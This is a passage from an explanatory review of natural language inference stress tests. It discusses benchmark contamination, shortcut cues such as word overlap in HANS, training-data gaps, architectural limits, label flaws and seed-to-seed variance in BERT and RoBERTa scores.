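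Contamination is the other difficulty. The 2018 sets have been on public websites for years, so newer models may have trained on their pairs and labels. This is less of a worry for BERT, which learned from books and Wikipedia. Qwen2.5's training text isn't public, and Miralles-González and colleagues consider comparisons between versions of the same model the most reliable. The gain from GRPO is therefore firmer evidence than the lead over RoBERTa.

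*Lost in Inference* directly tests whether memorised examples inflated accuracy on its five benchmarks. For each test example, it measures the share of the text that falls within a sequence of eight word pieces also found in the training data. It then compares accuracy on the full test set with accuracy on the examples below a given level of overlap. Inflation would make accuracy higher on the full set. The comparison showed virtually no inflation, although much of SNLI and MultiNLI had some overlap with the training data, probably because their premises come from public sources.

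That is only partly reassuring, because the check used two models that the team had trained from scratch on known data, and it did not cover Breaking NLI, the stress tests or the GLUE diagnostic set. Overlap would be especially hard to interpret for Breaking NLI and the stress tests. Breaking NLI takes its premises from SNLI's training set, and four of the stress tests are edited MultiNLI pairs, so a model could have seen most of the words in a test item without ever seeing the test.

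Programs generated most of the stress tests, so new versions would be easy to make. Testing a model with a tautology that isn't in the 2018 files, or with new antonym pairs, would show whether it scores high on the old files because it memorized them.

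## Why high benchmark accuracy coexisted with these failures

No single explanation covers all the 2018 failures, partly because they differ in kind. If a model scores 10%, something in the pairs is misleading it, while a drop from 70% to 50% may only mean that it handles unfamiliar text less well. Only the antonym and numerical scores were near or below chance.

| Test set | Score to compare with | Scores in 2018 | Result |
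|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 33% (chance) | 3.6–36.4% | Far below chance for five models, about chance for the sixth |
| Numerical reasoning | 33% (chance) | 21.2–31.3% | Below chance for all six |
| Negation | 33% (chance) | 39.5–52.4% | Above chance |
| Word overlap | 33% (chance) | 47.1–58.5% | Well above chance |
| Length mismatch | 33% (chance) | 47.3–65.0% | Well above chance |
| Spelling errors | 33% (chance) | 49.8–69.1% | Well above chance |
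| Breaking NLI | 87% (always "contradiction") | 51.9–65.6% without WordNet | Needs scores for each label |
| GLUE diagnostic set | R3 of 0 (uninformative answers) | R3 of 28 for the best baseline | Needs R3, on which people score 80 |

Researchers have offered or implied five explanations, and several can be true at once. A benchmark may not reveal a failure if the phenomenon involved is rare in its examples. Misleading cues, gaps in the training data and limits of the architecture may cause the failure itself. Flaws in a test can make a failure look larger than it is.

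### Rare sentence types barely affect an average

Suppose that type *k* makes up a share *w*<sub>k</sub> of a test set, and that a model gets a share *a*<sub>k</sub> of those examples right. Its overall accuracy is then

*A* = Σ<sub>k</sub> *w*<sub>k</sub> *a*<sub>k</sub>.

If a type of example makes up 1% of the test set, a model that gets all of those examples wrong loses only one percentage point of accuracy. A stress test contains only that type, so its score is the model's accuracy on those examples, *a*<sub>k</sub>.

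Williams and colleagues found that the hypothesis differs from its premise only by one added, replaced or moved word in 1.2% of MultiNLI pairs and 1.6% of SNLI pairs. One-word replacements, which make up all of Breaking NLI and the antonym test, must be rarer still. A model could get every such pair wrong and still score above 98% on either benchmark.

The error analysis by Naik and colleagues gives a similar estimate. Nie and Bansal's encoder gets about 26 of every 100 matched pairs wrong. Antonyms account for 5% of the sampled errors and numbers for 4%, or about 1.3 and 1.0 pairs per 100. Correcting both kinds of error would raise the encoder's score from 74.2% to about 76.5%.

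How often a linguistic feature appears in a benchmark depends on where the sentences come from. Modal verbs such as "could" and "should" appear in 28% of MultiNLI's development pairs but in under 1% of SNLI's, because SNLI is built from photo captions, which rarely need them. A model that cannot handle modal verbs would lose less than a percentage point of accuracy on SNLI but could lose many on MultiNLI.

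This argument doesn't work for common phenomena. Negation appears in 31% of MultiNLI's development pairs, so a model's general inability to handle it would noticeably lower its accuracy. Rarity also can't cause a failure, since people have no trouble with an unusual sentence like "The call is coming from outside the house!" The formula also doesn't guarantee that a model does equally well on antonyms in the benchmark and the stress test, and the available figures suggest that it doesn't.

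### Cues that help on the benchmark

Naik and colleagues point out that baseline models average 67% on the MultiNLI pairs tagged for antonyms, far above their scores on the antonym stress test. Nangia and colleagues published results by tag for three of the models in the suite:

| Model | Tagged MultiNLI pairs, matched | Tagged MultiNLI pairs, mismatched | Stress test, matched | Stress test, mismatched |
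|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM baseline | 67% | 58% | 13.2% | 9.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | 50% | 58% | 11.6% | 9.3% |
| Balazs and colleagues | 50% | 58% | 36.4% | 32.8% |

The tagged scores come from very few pairs. The antonym tag covers 3–4% of a sample of 1,000, or about 35 pairs. The scores for Balazs and colleagues are suspicious because they match another team's on all 26 combinations of tag and test set, although the two systems finished four points apart in the competition. Someone probably copied one column into the other. But for the BiLSTM baseline and the encoder by Chen and colleagues, the gaps are around 40 points or more, too large to be due to chance even with so few pairs.

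Antonyms in ordinary sentence pairs usually come with other differences, which probably explains why a model that relies on word overlap and other word cues can do fairly well on the tagged pairs but very badly on the stress test.

The benchmark results already showed signs of these failures. The BiLSTM baseline scored about 67% on MultiNLI as a whole, but Nangia and colleagues found that its accuracy fell to 50% on matched pairs and 58% on mismatched pairs when the two sentences shared more than 70% of their words. These high-overlap pairs made up 6–7% of the sample, so they had little effect on the average.

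A cue such as negation can raise a benchmark score. In MultiNLI, 48% of the pairs with negation are contradictions, compared with about a third of all pairs. Williams and colleagues found that the three baselines they tested score two to three points higher on pairs with negation than overall, and suggest that the models may be using negation to predict "contradiction".

The best evidence comes from pairs in which the same cue is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times and tested each copy on HANS, the set of template sentences about misleading shortcuts. These are the average scores:

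| Cue for entailment | Accuracy when the cue is right | Accuracy when the cue is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All the hypothesis's words occur in the premise | 96% | 28% |
| The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | 99% | 5% |
| The hypothesis is a complete clause or phrase of the premise | 99% | 13% |

On HANS, BERT is nearly perfect when the word-overlap cue gives the right answer and far below chance (50%, since there are two labels) when it doesn't. For example, it tends to label "The doctor near the actor danced" as entailing "The actor danced". Training on MultiNLI does little to correct this mistake, because only 0.9% of its pairs have a hypothesis formed just by deleting words from the premise.

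However, cues don't fully explain these failures. If the models simply relied on "not", the negation stress test would have produced extra false contradictions, but it didn't. A model that answered "contradiction" to every pair with negation would also get only 48% of those pairs right, while the weakest of the three baselines gets 67%. The models must therefore combine the cue with other information.

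### Gaps in the training data

A model may also fail because its training data contained nothing like the test. ESIM's accuracy on a word pair in Breaking NLI rose steeply with the number of training contradictions that contained the pair, and 100 examples were enough to make it ignore a tautology. MultiNLI's training set may also have few examples involving quantities. Most of its development set, which was written the same way, doesn't involve them, so Naik and colleagues had to take their premises from algebra problems.

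A gap in the training data affects some models more than others. Naik and colleagues found that the antonym pairs that Chen and colleagues' encoder recognised had appeared nearly twice as often in the training data as those that only Balazs and colleagues' encoder recognised. The Balazs encoder apparently needed fewer examples to learn a pair, even though it scores lower on MultiNLI.

Part of that advantage may be due to extra training data. According to Nangia and colleagues, the competition entry by Balazs and colleagues was trained on both SNLI and MultiNLI, while the one by Chen and colleagues was trained only on MultiNLI. SNLI's half a million pairs would add many antonyms. But Nie and Bansal also used SNLI, and their encoder scored only 15.1% on the matched antonym test.

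Missing training examples can explain almost any failure in hindsight, because every corpus lacks most possible sentences. This explanation is informative only if it predicts which additional examples would fix the problem. The retrained BiLSTM ignored "false is not true" but still failed on "green is not red", so adding examples may not fix the wider problem.

### What an architecture can't represent

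For some models, no training data could have helped. The CBOW baseline adds up the word vectors of each sentence. "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor" contain the same words, so both have the same vector *u*. The classifier receives

[*u*; *u*; 0; *u* ⊗ *u*],

which is exactly what it would receive if the second sentence repeated the first. It has to give both cases the same label, although a sentence entails itself and the doctor's visit doesn't entail the lawyer's. CBOW still gets 63.5% of the matched MultiNLI pairs right without any information about word order.

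Whole-word vectors similarly limit accuracy on the spelling test, and compressing the premise into one vector probably caused much of the drop in accuracy on the length-mismatch test.

Architecture is a much weaker explanation for the failures on antonyms and numbers. "Inside" and "outside" have different vectors, so any of these models could in principle learn the distinction. ESIM does no better than the sentence encoders on numbers, and Sanchez Carmona and colleagues found much the same weaknesses in three quite different designs. Failures that appear across designs are more likely to come from something the models share, such as training on SNLI.

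Pretraining complicates the comparison of architectures. Zhou and colleagues also tested ESIM with ELMo's pretrained word vectors, which raised its score from 77.4% to 79.8% on MultiNLI and from 78.5% to 83.2% on Breaking NLI, but left it at 21.0% on numbers, where BERT-base scored 39.0%. BERT differs from ESIM with ELMo in both architecture and form of pretraining, so these results can't separate the two effects.

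An architecture can also make a model more likely to learn some of the solutions it could represent than others, a preference called an inductive bias. If two rules fit the training data equally well, inductive bias or chance determines which one the model learns.

### Flaws in the tests

Some of the low scores are partly due to flaws in the tests. Naik and colleagues classified the antonyms in 100 pairs that two of their models both got wrong and in 100 that both got right. Relational antonyms, such as "employer" and "employee", made up 20% of the failures but only 1% of the successes. The contradiction label is often doubtful for relational antonyms, so the labels for some of these failures may be wrong.

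But 73% of the failures involved complementary antonyms, such as "inside" and "outside", which exclude each other. The contradiction label is most clearly correct for these pairs.

For the numerical test, annotators accepted 91% of the labels in a sample of 100 and considered 98% of the pairs trivial for people. Their agreement with the labels also suggests that they saw the premise and hypothesis columns in the right order. Crediting a model for every doubtful label would raise its score by at most about nine points. Nie and Bansal's encoder would then reach 30%, still below chance.

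Every example in the antonym test has the same label, and the numerical test follows surface rules that a model could learn. Both flaws could raise a model's score, so they are more of a reason to doubt high scores than the low scores of 2018. The odd wording of the tautologies can't explain much of the low scores either, since it had little effect on the labels people chose.

Some benchmark labels are also doubtful. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT, and all of them disagreed with the gold label on the same 526 of MultiNLI's 9,815 matched development pairs. In one of these pairs, the premise says that 58% of a company's beds are empty, and the hypothesis attributes the figure to a report that the premise doesn't mention, yet the gold label is "entailment". A model that labels this pair correctly by ordinary standards is marked wrong, so even a perfect benchmark score wouldn't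 show that a model understands every pair.

### A hundred copies of BERT

The copies of BERT had the same pretrained weights and MultiNLI training data. They differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and the order of the training examples, both of which depend on a random seed. McCoy and colleagues found that accuracy varied very little between copies on MultiNLI but a great deal on some parts of HANS. The correct answer to all the HANS examples below is "not entailment".

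| Test | Example | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, matched | – | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| Subject and object swapped | The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| "Unless" and similar words | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor → The senators ran | 14% | 41% | 70% |
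| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 0% | 1% | 4% |

A researcher who trained BERT once might conclude that it can't distinguish subjects from objects, while another who used a different seed might find that it does so better than chance, even though the two models have practically the same MultiNLI score. Every copy fails on passives, so any single run would have supported the right conclusion about them.

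On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the MultiNLI pairs, so even models with almost identical benchmark scores make somewhat different mistakes. All 100 copies were right on about two-thirds of the pairs, so their answers could differ only on the remaining third.

Architecture and training data alone cannot explain the variation, because both were the same for every copy of BERT. They allowed several solutions, and the random seed affected which one each copy learned. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many points with about equally low error, some using sentence structure and others relying on shortcuts. In their view, stronger inductive biases or training data that covers more linguistic phenomena could reduce the variation.

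Later work on the same copies supports the idea that they learned distinct solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues grouped the copies by whether a path of low training error connects their weights. This produced almost the same two groups as sorting them by performance on HANS's overlap examples. The copies that use syntax and those that treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words therefore seem to occupy separate regions of low error, or basins.

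### Why rule-built sets vary more

Zhou and colleagues found similar instability in several of the 2018 stress tests. Over ten runs with different seeds, BERT's lowest and highest scores on the numerical test were about ten points apart, while its MultiNLI scores hardly varied.

To explain the difference, they split the variance of the accuracy into two parts. Let *C*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if a model gets example *i* right and 0 otherwise. For *N* examples,

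Var(*A*) = (1/*N*²) Σ<sub>i</sub> Var(*C*<sub>i</sub>) + (2/*N*²) Σ<sub>i<j</sub> Cov(*C*<sub>i</sub>, *C*<sub>j</sub>).

The first sum measures how much the answer to each example changes between runs, and the second measures how much the answers to different examples change together. In a large test set, independent changes mostly cancel out, but the score jumps if a thousand answers change at once.

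The table gives the square root of each part for BERT-base, in percentage points. The parts add up only before taking the square root.

| Test set | Total standard deviation | From individual answers | From answers changing together |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, matched | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Antonyms | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Word overlap | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.88 |
| Numerical reasoning | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |

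On the numerical test, over 99% of the variance in the score comes from answers that change together, probably because a small number of rules produced all the pairs. The score on the 7,596 pairs is therefore only as stable as a score on roughly sixty unrelated pairs would be. If a new random seed changes how BERT responds to "more than" in the hypothesis, it changes the answers to hundreds of pairs. Scores on sets made from natural text, including the natural part of EQUATE, were more stable.

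The scores also fluctuate within a single training run. Zhou and colleagues saved each model every 500 training steps and found that neighbouring versions could differ greatly on the numerical test. Scores on SNLI and the two MultiNLI sets had correlations above 0.95 with one another, but little correlation with the word-overlap and numerical scores. Researchers normally keep the version that does best on the benchmark, which may not be the one that does best on these stress tests.

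To measure how much that choice lowers accuracy, the team instead selected the version of BERT-base that did best on 80% of a stress test and evaluated it on the remaining 20%. This raised average accuracy from 59.9% to 66.0% on word overlap and from 41.1% to 48.2% on numbers, with no extra training data. Some of the failure therefore depends on when training stops. But results still varied across seeds, and on word overlap the spread increased.

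### What a single run can support

The 2018 stress-test paper gives one score per model and test, but its main findings would probably hold with different random seeds. Over ten runs, ESIM's scores had a standard deviation of 1.0 point on the numbers test and 2.0 on the antonyms test. If the sentence encoders varied about as much, a different seed wouldn't bring a score of 15% up to chance. Small differences between models are less reliable. The encoder by Chen and colleagues beat the BiLSTM baseline by 1.3 points on word overlap, where ESIM's standard deviation was 1.5, so that lead isn't evidence of a better design.

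Single runs are less reliable for pretrained transformers. RoBERTa-large's score on the numerical test had a standard deviation of 5.25 points across seeds. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 7.4 points, so seeds alone could easily produce gaps of up to 15 points. In the 2020 comparison by Aspillaga and colleagues, RoBERTa's 8-point lead over BERT on this test is therefore too small to rank the two models, although its 4-point lead on MultiNLI is large enough.

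The same caution applies to methods meant to make models more robust. Zhou and colleagues note that several of these methods had improved scores on special test sets, but nobody had examined how stable the results were. If a gain of five points on the numerical test comes from comparing a single run before with a single run after, it may be due to chance.

Training several copies and keeping the one with the best benchmark score may not help either. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs of BERT-base on paraphrase recognition. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores were only 0.09 percentage points better than average on the test set. Most of the variation between runs came from luck with a particular set of examples. BERT-large showed much larger real differences between runs, so the benefit of choosing among copies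 depends on the model.

It is better to report the average and spread of several runs. Zhou and colleagues also recommend publishing the two parts of the variance, since a large shared part indicates that the test contains many near-copies of the same problem. With RoBERTa-large's spread on numbers, an average of ten runs would have a standard error of about 1.7 points. Adding examples from the same templates would barely reduce this error, because their answers would also change together between runs.
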